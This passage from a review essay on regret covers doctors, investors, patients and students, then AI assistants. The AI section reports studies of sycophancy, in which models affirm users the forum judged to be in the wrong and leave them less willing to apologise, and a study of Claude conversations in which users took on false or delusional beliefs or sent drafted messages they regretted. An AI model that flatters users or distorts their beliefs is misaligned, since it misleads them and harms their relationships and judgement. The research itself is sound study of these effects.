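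Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel worse about harm from a drug they gave than about harm from withholding one, in keeping with the principle "do no harm". They cite the "chagrin factor", a 1985 proposal that doctors avoid whichever action would cause them the most regret.

Doctors may also have found it easier to identify the cause of a bleed than the cause of a stroke. When a patient on warfarin bleeds, the drug is the obvious cause, but a doctor can attribute an untreated patient's stroke to the heart condition. That patient may have refused warfarin, or had a stomach ulcer that made it too dangerous, in which case the stroke gives the doctor no reason to treat the next patient differently. A doctor can also remember the patients who bled on warfarin, but can't know which of the others who took it would have had a stroke without it. Her experience will therefore make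 the drug look worse than it is, even if she feels no regret.

The asymmetry is less certain than it appears. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise in the odds of prescribing after a stroke but could easily have missed a smaller one, so the estimated rises of 22% and 23% later in the year may be real. The asymmetry is clearest from day 91 to day 180, when prescribing fell sharply after a bleed and hardly changed after a stroke.

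The study may also include doctors who did not make the choice in question and so had no decision of their own to regret. The researchers assigned each patient to the doctor who billed for most of the patient's heart care in the six months after the bleed or stroke, and some of these doctors may have taken over the patient's care only then.

Doctors sometimes respond to harm caused by not acting. In *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, an article in The Conversation, the health economist Manasvini Singh says that doctors who miss an important diagnosis order more tests for later patients. She thinks this may be useful, especially if they had been ordering too few.

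### The next delivery

Singh's study, *Heuristics in the delivery room* (2021), covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two teaching hospitals over 21 years. She examined whether doctors were more likely to switch between vaginal and caesarean delivery for their next patient after a delivery with complications.

Doctors switched delivery methods slightly more often after complications. After a complicated caesarean, they were 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery, according to UMass Amherst, Singh's university. After a complicated vaginal delivery, they were 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to switch to a caesarean. The ranges reflect different statistical models. The largest estimates amount to a 3.4% increase in the chance of a vaginal delivery and a 3.6% increase in the chance of a caesarean.

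The effect was also brief. *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary on the study, reports that complications in a doctor's previous delivery had no effect if it was more than 72 hours earlier, and that complications two, three or four deliveries back made no difference.

This pattern is hard to explain as learning. A doctor's consecutive patients are not especially alike, so complications in one delivery are little help in choosing the best method for the next. If they did help, a delivery four patients ago should count almost as much as the last one, just as the commuter's clear days counted as much as the traffic jam. More experienced doctors switched more often, so the habit did not seem to fade with practice.

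Singh estimates that each hospital may have performed about 23 inappropriate caesareans and 50 inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year as a result. These figures are probably too high, because they seem to apply the largest effects to every delivery, when only those that followed a complicated one should be affected. The two hospitals averaged about 2,060 deliveries a year each, and 1.1% of that is 23 while 2.4% is 49.

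Singh also found signs of harm to the next patient. The mother or baby was more likely to die when the doctor had switched after a complicated delivery than after an uncomplicated one. Li and Colby add that these patients were less likely to go straight home and made more outpatient visits, but they describe the harm as small. Bapu Jena, a doctor and health policy researcher at Harvard, finds the analysis convincing but points out in Tradeoffs that the records do not include the original birth plan. Some apparent switches may have been planned all along.

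A complicated vaginal birth made these doctors more likely to operate, so unlike the doctors in the warfarin study, they did not simply intervene less after a bad outcome. They seem to have avoided whatever they had just done, much like the blackjack players.

### Shares that rose after the sale

Suppose an investor sells a share at £10 and it rises to £14. She may regret selling, and if she buys it back she pays £4 more than she received. If the share falls to £7 instead, buying it back makes the sale look clever. But she can't tell from her selling price whether the share is worth buying today.

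In *Once burned, twice shy*, Strahilevitz, Odean and Barber (2011) found that investors tended not to buy back shares that they had sold at a loss or that had risen since the sale. Each time someone bought shares, the researchers checked which shares that person had sold in the previous 252 trading days, or about a year. The records covered 66,465 American households at one broker between 1991 and 1996 and 596,314 investors at another between 1997 and 1999, according to UC Davis' *Investors driven by emotion, not facts*.

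Published accounts differ on the size of the second tendency. Haas Alumni's *Professor Terrance Odean* (2011), a summary from Odean's university, reports that investors were one-half to two-thirds more likely to buy back a share that had fallen since the sale than one that had risen. *Losing from Naive Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao, 2015), which reanalysed the first broker's data, reports that the rate was roughly double. Buying back was uncommon in either case. In Jiao's analysis, investors took about 3.8% of their opportunities to buy back shares sold at a gain and 1.6% of their opportunities when the shares had been sold at a loss. The main comparison covered only the year after a sale, so it can't show how much longer the reluctance lasted.

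Avoiding shares that had risen may not have cost investors money. Strahilevitz and colleagues argue that trading in ways that feel good is expensive, because individuals pay commission and lose on average to institutions. But these are mainly costs of trading, and an investor who doesn't buy back a share pays no commission on it. Jiao notes that the study could not separate investors who bought shares back profitably from those who did not.

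There is more direct evidence that a different habit costs professionals money. In a 2018 study by Du, Niessen-Ruenzi and Odean, which The Evidence-Based Investor summarises, fund managers preferred to buy back shares they had sold at a gain, even after moving to another fund. Those shares then did about 5% a year worse than the ones they bought back after selling at a loss. These managers were returning to old successes, which is different from avoiding a reminder of a sale they regretted.

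Even without regret, investors might avoid shares that have risen. Jiao cites earlier research in which individuals generally bought after prices had fallen and sold after they had risen. Someone who likes a bargain will buy back a share at £7 but not at £14. *Individual Investors Repurchasing Behavior* found the same two tendencies among 5,128 investors between 2003 and 2007, and the further a share had fallen since the sale, the more likely they were to buy it back. Either regret or a preference for bargains could explain that. A better test would compare people who had sold a share with similar investors who had never owned it, to see whether the sellers were more likely to avoid it after a rise.

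Experience seems to help investors stop avoiding shares they once sold at a loss. Jiao found that the most frequent traders hardly avoided such shares, though they were still about twice as likely to buy back shares they had sold at a gain. But these traders may have been different from the start, rather than changing with practice.

### Regret, blame, memory or ordinary updating

Fear of blame could explain some of the doctors' behaviour. In *A qualitative and quantitative cross‐sectional study on the past, present, and future*, a paper on vaginal delivery, 250 of 400 Turkish obstetricians said that fear of being sued had a high or very high influence on their decisions about caesareans. This fear would better explain a switch to caesareans after a bad vaginal birth than a switch to vaginal delivery after a bad caesarean. Fear of blame does not explain the behaviour of private investors,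 who answer only to themselves.

Vivid memory fits the brief effect in the delivery room better than regret does. Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) describes how attempts at vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean became much rarer once an obstetrician had seen a patient's uterus rupture or heard of such a case. This is an anecdote, but regret would not explain the change in obstetricians who had only heard of a rupture, because they had made no choice to regret.

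Ordinary updating means revising a belief after new evidence, with or without any feeling. It could produce a lasting change like the one in the warfarin study, but one case should rarely change a well-informed belief by much. Suppose a doctor knows of 1,000 patients on warfarin, of whom 10 had a serious bleed in a year. If one more patient bleeds, the rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which is little reason to withhold the drug from a quarter of the patients who would have received it. A doctor who relied only on the 20 patients she had treated herself would revise her estimate far more, even if she felt calm.

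To find out how much of this is regret, researchers have to ask doctors. *Mode of Delivery in Greece* reports obstetricians' regret about the births of their own children, not about their care of patients. Of 149 whose first child was born vaginally, six regretted the delivery, and those six reported more complications, such as tears and heavy bleeding. Their regret seems to have depended on how the birth went, which nobody could have fully known in advance.

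To study regret in medical care, researchers could ask doctors soon after a patient's serious bleed how much they regretted prescribing the drug, how much they feared a complaint and how likely they now thought another bleed was. They could then track the doctors' prescriptions for a year, along with those of colleagues who had heard about the bleed but had not treated the patient. If the colleagues cut back just as much, regret over one's own decision would not be needed to explain the change. The researchers would also have to count later strokes and bleeds to find out whether the doctors who felt the most regret later treated their patients better.

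## Surveys and follow-up studies of people who live with regret

Records of prescriptions and share trades show what people did next but not how they felt. In surveys, researchers ask people directly about regret, often years after the event, but seldom check whether those people went on to choose better.

### A feeling that people value

People tend to think well of regret. Saffrey, Summerville and Roese (2008), in *Praise for Regret*, asked 45 adults what they thought of thirteen emotions. They agreed more with favourable statements about regret (for example, that it keeps them from repeating mistakes) than with unfavourable ones (for example, that it is pointless), with averages of 4.62 and 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. For the other eight negative emotions combined, the averages were about equal (3.96 and 3.85).

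Two of the three favourable statements were about learning, which may have given regret an advantage over emotions that are useful in other ways. For this reason, 54 students in a second study rated twelve negative emotions on five possible benefits. Regret had the highest average on all five. The students valued it most for helping them avoid mistakes and harm (5.94) and least for helping them get on with other people (3.96). Guilt scored closest to regret, and none of the five differences between them was statistically significant.

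Saffrey and colleagues stress that they measured people's beliefs about regret, not its effects. A blackjack player who regretted stopping at 18 and drew a card the next time could sincerely agree that regret keeps him from repeating mistakes, even though stopping wasn't a mistake. Someone who became more patient after regretting an argument can't tell whether that would have happened anyway. People may also look for something good in an experience because it was painful, in which case their praise for regret is partly a way of coping with it.

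The students also rated themselves as more prone to regret than a close friend (5.07 against 4.31). They may have known more about their own feelings than about their friend's, or they may have thought that regret reflects well on a person. If some people do think this, they may report more regret than they feel. Part of the questionnaire measured curiosity about how other options would have turned out, so a high score did not necessarily mean much pain.

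### Regret that keeps coming back

Surveys of mental health give a less favourable picture of regret. For *Repetitive Regret, Depression, and Anxiety* (2009), Roese, Epstude and colleagues interviewed 370 American adults by telephone. They measured regret with statements such as "I think 'if only' a lot", and repetitive thought with statements about rehashing things said and done. They also asked how often people had felt hopeless, joyless or short of breath in the past week.

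Regret correlated with general distress (.44), loss of pleasure (.41) and physical signs of anxiety (.30), on a scale where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. It still predicted all three after the researchers adjusted for repetitive thought.

Regret was much more strongly linked to distress among people who kept going over the past. Among people one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above average in repetitive thought, each extra standard deviation of regret went with about half a standard deviation more distress. Among people one standard deviation below average, the increase was about a seventh of a standard deviation. However, repetitive thought did not clearly strengthen the link between regret and anxiety or loss of pleasure.

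Roese and colleagues suggest that therapists try to reduce the repetition of regretful thoughts so that people can keep what is useful in regret. This is sensible if a person learns "I should have asked first" the first time she thinks it and gets only distress from the fiftieth. But the survey did not measure what anyone had learned.

Only about one in five eligible people completed the interview. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by sex, race and age, but this would not correct the results if very unhappy people were less willing to talk. People with lower incomes also reported more regret, a relationship almost as strong as the one between regret and distress. They may have made worse choices, had worse options, or lost more when an ordinary choice went wrong.

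A larger body of evidence shows a weaker link. *Upward counterfactual thinking and depression* (Broomhall, Phillips and colleagues, 2017) combined 42 results from 13,168 people and found an average correlation of .26 between "if only" thoughts and symptoms of depression. Regret itself correlated with these symptoms about as strongly. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of .26 means that someone in the top half for "if only" thoughts has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for depression, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Many people who often think "if only" are therefore not especially depressed.

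### Which comes first

Regret and depression could each cause the other. The review *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* describes a study in which students made an imaginary hiring decision. Mildly depressed students regretted their choice more than the others did, whichever candidate they had chosen, so their regret seems to have come partly from their mood.

A third possibility is that some misfortune causes both the regret and the poor mental health. Among the British debt clients whose regrets Feeney and colleagues analysed, those who regretted an event outside their control had worse mental health than those who did not (16.17 against 12.66 on a questionnaire where higher scores are worse). Other kinds of regret, such as regret about overspending or about delay in seeking help, had no clear link with mental health. Losing a job through illness can make a person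 both miserable and regretful, even if the regret adds nothing to the misery.

Following people over time can help show which came first. Broomhall and colleagues found that the link was about as strong in studies that did this as in single surveys. That alone doesn't settle the order, because people who were depressed at the first interview would tend to be depressed at the next. In *Upward and Downward Counterfactual Thought after Loss*, Eisma, Epstude and colleagues (2021) surveyed bereaved people several times. "If only" thoughts about the bereaved person's own actions were associated with later mental health problems, while those that did not refer to anyone's actions were associated with problems at the start. This fits the idea that self-blame makes grief worse, though people who blame themselves may also have lost someone in more distressing circumstances.

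An experiment gives stronger evidence that imagining a better outcome can cause low mood. Broomhall and Phillips (2023), in *Upward counterfactual thinking and state depression*, asked 469 people in the Philippines to write either about how an unattained goal could have gone better or about something neutral. The first group felt more depressed afterwards, and regret accounted for the link between these thoughts and their mood. The effect appeared only among people who thought they had had little or moderate control over what happened.

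The experiment measured a passing mood, not an illness. Because the comparison was a neutral task, the experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from the "if only" thought and how much from simply remembering a failure. To separate the two, a third group could have described the failure without imagining a better result.

Blaming someone else may not bring relief either. *An Exploration of the Relationship Between Counterfactual Thinking and Depression* (Broomhall, 2020) reports two surveys in which people who had more "if only" thoughts about other people's actions also had more symptoms of depression. Roese and Epstude had proposed that such thoughts could ease bad feelings by shifting the blame.

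Depression may also make regret less useful. According to *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*, depressed students who had imagined how a bad event in their lives could have gone differently felt less prepared for a similar event than other students. In another study, moderately depressed students tended to focus on causes they could control, which restored some of their sense of control over the event. This did not seem to work when the depression was more severe.

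The review of depression and decision-making describes a computer task in which people with major depression reported less regret than others, particularly if they were apathetic. A low regret rating can therefore come from someone who has stopped caring how things turn out.

### When nothing can be undone

Older people have less time to correct what they regret. The psychologists Wrosch and Heckhausen summarized their findings in the title of a 2002 paper, *Perceived control of life regrets: Good for young and bad for old adults*. A twenty-five-year-old who thinks she caused her own regret can use that belief to change something, but an eighty-year-old with the same belief may only blame himself.

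Wrosch and colleagues later tested whether older people could be helped to let go of their regrets. *The relationship between life regrets and well-being*, a review, describes their experiment, in which older adults who did a writing exercise felt their regret less intensely over time. This protected them from the sleep problems that went with intense regret. The review also cites a survey in which women who had fully accepted their regrets reported the best psychological and physical well-being, and those who had not accepted them at all reported the worst physical well-being. The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because good health may make acceptance easier.

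Brassen and colleagues compared young adults, healthy older adults and older adults with depression in *Don't Look Back in Anger!* (Science, 2012). Participants opened boxes one at a time, collecting money until they either stopped or found a devil and lost everything from that round. Those who stopped saw how much further they could safely have gone. Young people and depressed older people took more risks after seeing that they had missed a large gain, but healthy older people did not.

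The healthy older people may have been right to ignore a missed gain, whatever their age, because it didn't help predict where the devil would be in the next round. In Red & Black, a similar game, players who regretted stopping too early in one game went on too long in the next. The healthy older people were also healthy before the game began, so the result can't show whether ignoring missed chances had kept them well, although it is often taken as evidence that disengaging from regret protects emotional health in old age.

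The opportunity principle implies that regret weakens as the chance to correct it disappears. In the American telephone survey, though, older people reported about as much regret as younger people. The survey's statistics show that older people reported less repetitive thought, although the paper's discussion states the opposite. Perhaps people keep their regrets as they age but think about them less often.

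People can't always tell what can still be put right. In *Life satisfaction, regret, and death reflection among older adults in Turkey*, one man regretted smoking and drinking and said that his lungs were ruined. One woman wished she had gotten surgery on her leg years earlier, and a doctor might be able to tell her whether an operation would still help. Another woman regretted neglecting her health but added, "this was also my destiny." That belief may spare her some self-blame, but it could also discourage her from seeking treatment that would still help.

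HIV raises the same problem for younger people. Epstude and Jonas (2015) studied regret "in the face of inevitability" among HIV-positive men as part of the University of Groningen research project *A functional approach to counterfactual thoughts*. The infection is permanent, but a man who has it still decides whether to take his medication. Thinking "if only I had used a condom" can't undo his infection, but thinking "if only I had been tested sooner" might lead him to tell a former partner to get tested.

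Letting go of a regret may be good for a person even if, as some philosophers argue, the regret is fitting. The lorry driver might sleep better after a writing exercise and still believe that the child's death was terrible.

### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers often treat regret as one of the results of care. Most measure it with the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients rate five statements about a decision they have made on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer counts as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with 100 for the most regretful, and the score is the average of the patient's five answers.

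Patients can reach the same score for very different reasons, as the three people who answered 7 did. In this invented example, the patient who lost the hearing in one ear has the same score as a patient who agreed to an operation in a hurry and came through it well.

| Statement | Lost hearing after a good decision | Unharmed after a hasty decision |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Strongly agree: 0 | Undecided: 50 |
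| I regret the choice that was made | Agree: 75 | Undecided: 50 |
| I would make the same choice again | Agree: 25 | Undecided: 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly agree: 100 | Strongly disagree: 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | Strongly agree: 0 | Undecided: 50 |
| Score | 40 | 40 |

Both patients count as highly regretful on this scale. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* explains that researchers commonly set the threshold at a score above 25. That threshold is low. A patient who agrees with the three favourable statements and disagrees with the other two, but none of them strongly, scores exactly 25. If she is instead undecided about just one of the five, she scores 30 and counts as highly regretful.

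Regret scores differ widely between groups of patients. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 136 people who had received injections to help their vocal folds close averaged 10, and 61% reported no regret. *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy* reported an average of 24, with 39% of patients scoring above 25. The 1,373 Canadians in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* averaged 29, and half scored above 25. But that survey asked about the most difficult decision each person had faced, which probably raised the scores. Its highest average, 41, was among people whose hardest decision was whether to stop treatment.

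The wording of the question also affects how much regret people report. The vocal fold patients' average regret score was lowest on the statement that uses the word "regret" (7) and highest on the one about making the same choice again (15). Some people apparently doubted that they would choose the treatment again but did not say they regretted it. In *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*, 59% of patients showed at least some regret on the five-item scale, but 37% did on a single question from another questionnaire.

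### Complications, poor decisions or both

A complication raises the regret score almost by definition, since one of the five statements is about harm, but harm doesn't fully explain high scores. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions* (2016), a systematic review by Becerra Pérez and colleagues, found that scores were generally low, averaging about 16. Higher scores were most often associated with poor physical results, anxiety, dissatisfaction with the decision and decisional conflict (feeling unsure or torn about what to choose).

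A later study, *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, also found a link between regret and decisional conflict among people who had seen a family doctor, although only 12% of them had moderate or strong regret. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* cites studies in which cancer patients regretted their decisions less if their doctor had shown more empathy.

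So high regret scores seem to follow both bad results and bad experiences of deciding. But a bad experience of deciding does not mean the decision was bad. A patient may feel torn because she understands that two treatments are almost equally good, and she may feel less certain than a patient whose doctor has misinformed him. A kind doctor could lower a patient's regret without improving the choice of treatment. Patients may also remember a consultation as worse than it was if researchers ask about it only after a complication.

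The evidence on anxiety and depression is mixed. Psychological distress did not predict regret among the spinal patients. *Anxiety, depression, and regret of donation in living kidney donors* found almost no correlation between regret and either condition. But only 16 of 749 donors (2.1%) said they regretted donating, so a link would be hard to detect.

The donors' answers suggest that people can make a permanent choice with little regret. Hospitals screen donors carefully, so most may have decided well and recovered well. Donors may also be unwilling to say that they regret donating, especially if the kidney went to a relative. The single question can't separate these explanations.

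Researchers could separate the effects of complications and poor decisions on regret by recording what each patient knew before treatment, then comparing patients who had the same complication. If poorly informed patients regretted their choice more than well-informed ones, regret would reflect how they decided. If both groups regretted it equally, a high score would mostly reflect the harm. Researchers would also need to study patients without complications, because a badly informed patient who recovers well may never find out that there was anything to regret.

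### Students who can still change course

University students can often act on what they regret before they graduate. Ranellucci (2025), in *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets*, asked 152 students, many of them postgraduates, to describe their most severe academic regret. About a quarter regretted choosing the wrong class, programme or university, and 23% regretted poor effort, persistence or results. Among 128 students on an introductory computer science course, poor effort or results was the most common regret, at 37%. Others regretted not seeking help, or bad timing such as taking too long to finish a degree.

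In the first group, students with more intense regret found their classes more emotionally draining and felt more negative emotions about them. They also cared more about outperforming other students and not looking incompetent. They were not clearly more determined to learn as much as they could, the goal one would most expect from the functional theory.

The second group answered similar questions about their computer science course, and the intensity of their regret predicted none of these things. Ranellucci suggests that regret about university in general may affect how students feel about their studies as a whole but not about one course. That is possible, but the two groups also differed in age and subject, and some of the links in the first group may have arisen by chance.

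Neither study shows whether regret helped or harmed anyone's work. Both surveyed students only once and did not record how much they studied afterwards or what grades they got. The intensity scores also mainly measured pain. Students reported how embarrassed or otherwise upset they had felt about the regret in recent months, so a student could score low and still have made a good plan.

Under the opportunity principle, students should regret their lack of effort more strongly than the timing of their degree, because they can still work harder but can't go back and start at eighteen. In both groups, the intensity of regret did not clearly differ by kind. But every student had described their worst regret, so intensity may have had little room to vary. A better test would be to ask each student about one regret of each kind, then follow them until the next exams to see whether those who most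 regretted their lack of effort studied more.

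## Evidence from people who use AI assistants

A student who regrets a poor exam can study harder for the next one, and someone who regrets hurting a friend can apologise. Many people now discuss their quarrels with an AI assistant before trying to resolve them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. The advice could affect whether they regret what they did and whether they put it right while they still can.

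### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or affirm the user regardless of merit. Researchers had mostly measured it as agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues instead looked at whether models approve of what users have done. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while disagreeing with her.

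Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of texts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents. The third contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

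On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was 0% by design, and the models averaged 51%. The models also affirmed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

For the advice and the harmful actions, these rates leave out replies that did not clearly approve or disapprove, which were the majority. The typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still affirmed far more often than people when the unclear replies were counted in other ways.

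The Reddit result is harder to interpret. Each model had to pick one of two verdicts, and the forum had ruled against every poster in the set. A model choosing at random would have sided with about half of the posters, and the actual models came close to that. Their verdicts could reflect flattery or just poor judgement about quarrels. The requests for advice are better evidence of flattery because people affirmed some of those actions and not others. Cheng and colleagues ran all these tests between March and August 2025, so the figures describe the models of that time.

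### A real quarrel, discussed in eight rounds

Cheng and colleagues ran experiments in the United States to test how affirmation affects people. The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The journal article added a third, in which some participants believed a person had written the reply, bringing the total to 2,405. The table compares people who received an affirming reply with those who received a disapproving one.

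| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style (preprint and journal) | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI (journal only) | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past quarrel, live chat (preprint and journal) | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

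For the imagined quarrels, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. In the live chat, which was closer to ordinary use, participants discussed a real conflict of their own, such as one about leaving somebody out, for eight rounds with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

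Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The affirming model left people about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to take those steps. They still rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

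The affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The disapproving version was more artificial because it had instructions to find fault with whatever the person had done.

That matters because there was no neutral version. People's self-ratings, calculated from the percentages, were about 5.2 after the affirming model and 4.2 after the disapproving one. The affirming model raised their ratings by one point if they would have rated themselves 4.2 without any conversation, but if they would have rated themselves 5.2, it had no effect and the disapproving model lowered their ratings. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version is difficult to write because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They could have avoided the problem by asking for a rating before the chat, or by adding a group who thought about the quarrel alone.

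It is also unclear who was in the right in the real quarrels. A woman whose friend had been bullying her may have had nothing to apologise for. A model that told her so would have given good advice, and becoming less willing to apologise would be an improvement for her. The imagined quarrels are stronger evidence of bad advice, because many other people had read the same story and sided against the person the participant was playing.

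### Intentions, not regret

None of the experiments measured regret. The closest measure was people's belief that they were in the right, which is roughly the opposite of self-blame, one source of regret in decision justification theory. If that theory is correct, people who talked to the affirming model should have regretted their behaviour less. But someone who is sure she was right can still regret losing a friend.

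The experiments also did not measure what people did later. In the imagined quarrels, participants wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but these apologies were addressed to a character in a story. Following up the people in the live chat would not have fully solved the problem, because the researchers told everyone at the end that they had decided in advance which side the model would take, which gave participants information an ordinary user doesn't have.

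The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This could plausibly affect regret, because a thought such as "if only I had asked her first" depends on noticing that she minded. In the box experiments, children who had felt no regret mostly chose the better box once an adult had asked them what was inside. An assistant that asked "How did she take it?" might help an adult in a similar way, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

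When people were told that an AI had written the reply, they trusted it less and rated it lower than when they thought a person had written it, but it affected their judgement of the quarrel just as much. Those who saw the source as more objective were affected more, and many participants described the affirming model as "fair" or "honest".

### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

Expressions of regret appear in *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, including Sharma, who designed and ran the analysis.

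The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant leads people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. They call this disempowerment. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of a user who sends a cover letter exactly as Claude wrote it, although it stresses qualifications she is not fully confident in and leaves out her real reasons for wanting the job.

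Claude models read and classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a test, the main classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. The scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a conversation that the classifier rated "mild" and the human rated "moderate" still counted toward that figure.

Most conversations showed no sign of a problem. The most common severe risk was that Claude might distort the user's beliefs, which the classifier found in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

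A risk of harm is different from harm, and a transcript seldom shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had happened. For actions, their main sign was expressed regret. If a user sends a message that Claude drafted and then writes "it wasn't me", she is probably reporting that the message did not reflect what she thought or felt. Her regret is a record of harm. She may also learn to write her own messages, but the researchers did not follow users over time to find out.

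### What the researchers counted as regret

By this method, people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. A conversation qualified only if the user had done something because of Claude and then expressed regret or resentment about it, or recognised that it did not reflect their own judgement. Sharma and colleagues report that these users frequently expressed regret, but this is partly because expressing regret was one of the ways a conversation could qualify.

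The user also had to connect the regret to Claude. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would count, but "I made a terrible decision last week" would not. This is reasonable because people bring an assistant many regrets that it had no part in causing. But under the classifier's instructions, a remark such as "I'm so stupid" is also not enough by itself. The classifier could therefore miss someone who sends Claude's message, loses a friend over it and blames only herself. Self-blame is central to most psychologists' definitions of regret, so the 0.018% is closer to a rate of complaints about Claude than to a rate of regret.

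The rule also included people who regretted using Claude at all, such as someone who kept returning to it despite wanting to stop, so some of the 270 conversations may involve no bad advice.

The method probably also missed people whose messages got good results. Many of the users who expressed regret had been rejected or blocked, or had made a conflict worse. Suppose two men each send a declaration of love that Claude wrote and that they don't quite mean. One gets no reply and writes "I should have listened to my own intuition". The other gets a date and has no reason to come back and complain, although his message was no more sincere.

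### Messages people regretted and beliefs they kept

The researchers used a different rule for false beliefs. A conversation qualified if Claude had led the user to adopt a false belief or hold one more firmly. It also qualified if the user had acted on the belief or regretted holding it. Regret was one possible sign among several, and most of these users expressed none and continued to believe what they had been told.

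| | Acted against their own values | Adopted or deepened a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 0.018% | 0.048% |
| Approximate number | 270 | 720 |
| Was regret or something similar required? | Yes | No |
| What most users expressed | Regret | Continued belief |
| Approval, in a separate sample | Well below average | Above average |

The two rates can't show that false beliefs are more common than actions people regret, because only one of the rates required regret. Sharma and colleagues think both are probably too low, since many people never return to report what happened. That is likely, but when cases are so rare, classifier errors could also make the rates too high. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 10,000 would produce 150 false cases, more than half of the 270.

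The researchers published a summary of about 50 conversations of each kind. In one group, people had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to partners, former partners and relatives, then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "you made me do stupid things". (These phrases illustrate what users wrote and are not exact quotations.) In the other group, people had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or became isolated. Most still expressed these beliefs, and some thanked Claude.

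The second group seems to have been harmed at least as badly as the first but to regret it less. One reason may be that they had no clear moment when they discovered their mistake. Someone who sends a clumsy message can tell from the reply, or the lack of one, that it went badly, but someone who thinks his family is spying on him can take their denials as proof. If he leaves them to escape a plot he believes in, he can't regret leaving until he stops believing in it.

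The difference may look larger than it is, because a user can express a firmer belief immediately, while regret often takes time. The analysis covered each conversation separately, so if the man realised his mistake in January and said so in a new chat, his December conversation would still show only belief.

### What users rated highly

The approval figures come from another sample of more than 500,000 conversations, which users marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user had actually taken on a false belief. Approval was well below average only when users had acted against their values or had adopted a moral judgement they later disowned.

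Those low ratings are not independent evidence that regret indicates harm, because a user who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is repeating the complaint with a thumbs down. The high ratings are more informative because they show that people can approve of a conversation that misled them. But people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer.

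High ratings do not automatically lead to worse models. Developers often train an assistant using a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, having it choose among 32 replies to each. The replies it chose were about as likely as the others to take over the user's judgement. This preference model therefore did not favour such replies as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings did, but it did not discourage them either. Asking users about regret instead of approval would change the incentive, though not necessarily for the better.

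### People who keep coming back

A single conversation reveals little about the effects of months of use. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, they wrote 92 diary entries and shared 75 chats, and each then gave an interview. All of them valued the convenience. The chatbots' personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to help build trust, but it also seemed to make people less likely to remember that they were talking to a machine.

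The study was about trust, and its design would have missed much of the regret people might feel. Participants wrote their entries within a few hours of a chat, before most advice could have had consequences. All the participants were still frequent users, so the sample excluded anyone who had followed bad advice a year earlier and given up on chatbots.

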